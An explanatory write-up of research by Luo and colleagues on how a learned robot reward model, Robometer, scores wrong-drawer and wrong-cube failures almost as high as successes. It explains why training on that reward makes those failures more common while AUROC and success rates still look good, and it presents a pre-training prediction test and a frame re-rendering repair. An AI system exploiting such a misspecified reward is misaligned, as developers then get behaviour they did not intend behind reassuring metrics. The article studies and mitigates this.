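### Why a good AUROC hides the problem

A careful developer would test Robometer before using it as a reward. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, meaning it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, the rate was only 53.9%, barely better than chance.

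The overall figure is an average over two groups of failures, weighted by their size. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, or about 17%. In most of the other 352, the robot made little progress. The AUROC for those failures follows from the other two:

```
overall = share × wrong-drawer + (1 − share) × other failures
0.850   = 0.17  × 0.539        + 0.83        × other failures

other failures = (0.850 − 0.092) / 0.83 ≈ 0.91
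```

Robometer was therefore very good at recognising attempts that had achieved little, and these made up most of the average. The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if it had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored every one below. A developer who saw only 0.850 couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth.

### Why success rises as well

A developer might also check that the policy succeeds more often after training. It did, because the reward was right about most failures. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result for training that penalises a policy for moving too far from where it started. For the ideal policy under such a penalty, the new share of each outcome is:

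```
new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) for that outcome)
                      / (average of exp(r/β) for all attempts)
```

Here `r` is the reward and `β` is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts, even if successful attempts score higher.

The table applies this to the drawer task. The last column is a rough illustration that uses `β = 0.5` and each group's average score in place of the individual attempts' scores.

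| Outcome | Share before | Average Robometer score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | about 0.18 | 47% |

The average score over all attempts is 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both score far above it, so both become more common and the other failures become less common. Using each attempt's own score, Luo and colleagues calculated that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. Over eight training runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The calculation may have underestimated the increase in wrong-drawer failures because it only accounts for changes in how often the policy does things it already did.

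Recordings from a related experiment fit this explanation. Luo and colleagues began with a different policy and cabinet layout, and compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Of the attempts that had failed in ways other than choosing the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and slightly more wrong-drawer failures became successes.

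Measuring success works better as a check when training pushes harder towards the highest scores. In one experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise, and some of the patterns that scored highest led to the wrong drawer. In one run, training on Robometer cut successes from 12 to 4 out of 64, a drop that anyone measuring success would have noticed, and raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54.

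Measuring success with the reward model itself is riskier. Training on Robometer raised the average Robometer score by 0.137, while training on the simulator's measurement raised it by 0.062. The policies trained on Robometer scored higher even though they opened the wrong drawer more often.

### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a test that a developer can run before training. The developer collects one set of attempts from the starting policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training should make these failures more common. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

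In one task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube of nearly the same red beside the first. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its colour. When it stacked the wrong cube, it usually did so instead of stacking the correct one, so the useful comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether or not it was the correct cube.

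With the correct cube in the first position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks. With the cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52, so they predicted no increase. They also predicted no increase for a third arrangement, where the correct cube was in the first position and the second cube was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue.

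| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cube first, other cube nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Correct cube second, other cube nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Correct cube first, other cube nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the two arrangements with no increase, training on Robometer raised the success rate to more than 80%. Training on the same reward model can therefore work well or badly depending on where the cubes are, and a test that uses only one arrangement could easily miss this.

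The predictions were right in all nine of the main training experiments, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The developer still has to know which mistake to test for. An arm that learned to push the cabinet over would be counted under "other failure", where averaging could hide its scores.

### Repairing the reward

Lowering the reward for wrong-drawer failures would normally require someone to label them. Luo and colleagues avoided this by changing the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the software renders the eight frames again with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position. The robot and the named object stay where they were in each frame.

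If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position and the middle drawer still closed, so the attempt looks as if it achieved nothing. On the starting policy's attempts, using these frames lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Scores for successes barely changed.

Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on the simulator's measurement produced. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, drawer policies trained on the new scores succeeded in 18.3% of attempts. They opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%, less than half as often as policies trained on Robometer's original scores.

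In a further experiment, the software rendered the frames again without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that set the reward to zero if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. With this rule, successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the starting policy had slightly nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successes.

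The repair also removes the evidence of side effects. If an arm put the apple in the bowl but knocked the pear onto the floor, the new frames would show the pear back on the table, and the robot would not be penalized. A developer who cares about the pear would need to add a separate penalty. The method also needs a simulator during training, since nobody can move a real drawer back after the camera has recorded it. For reward models in general, Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot does the right thing to the wrong object.
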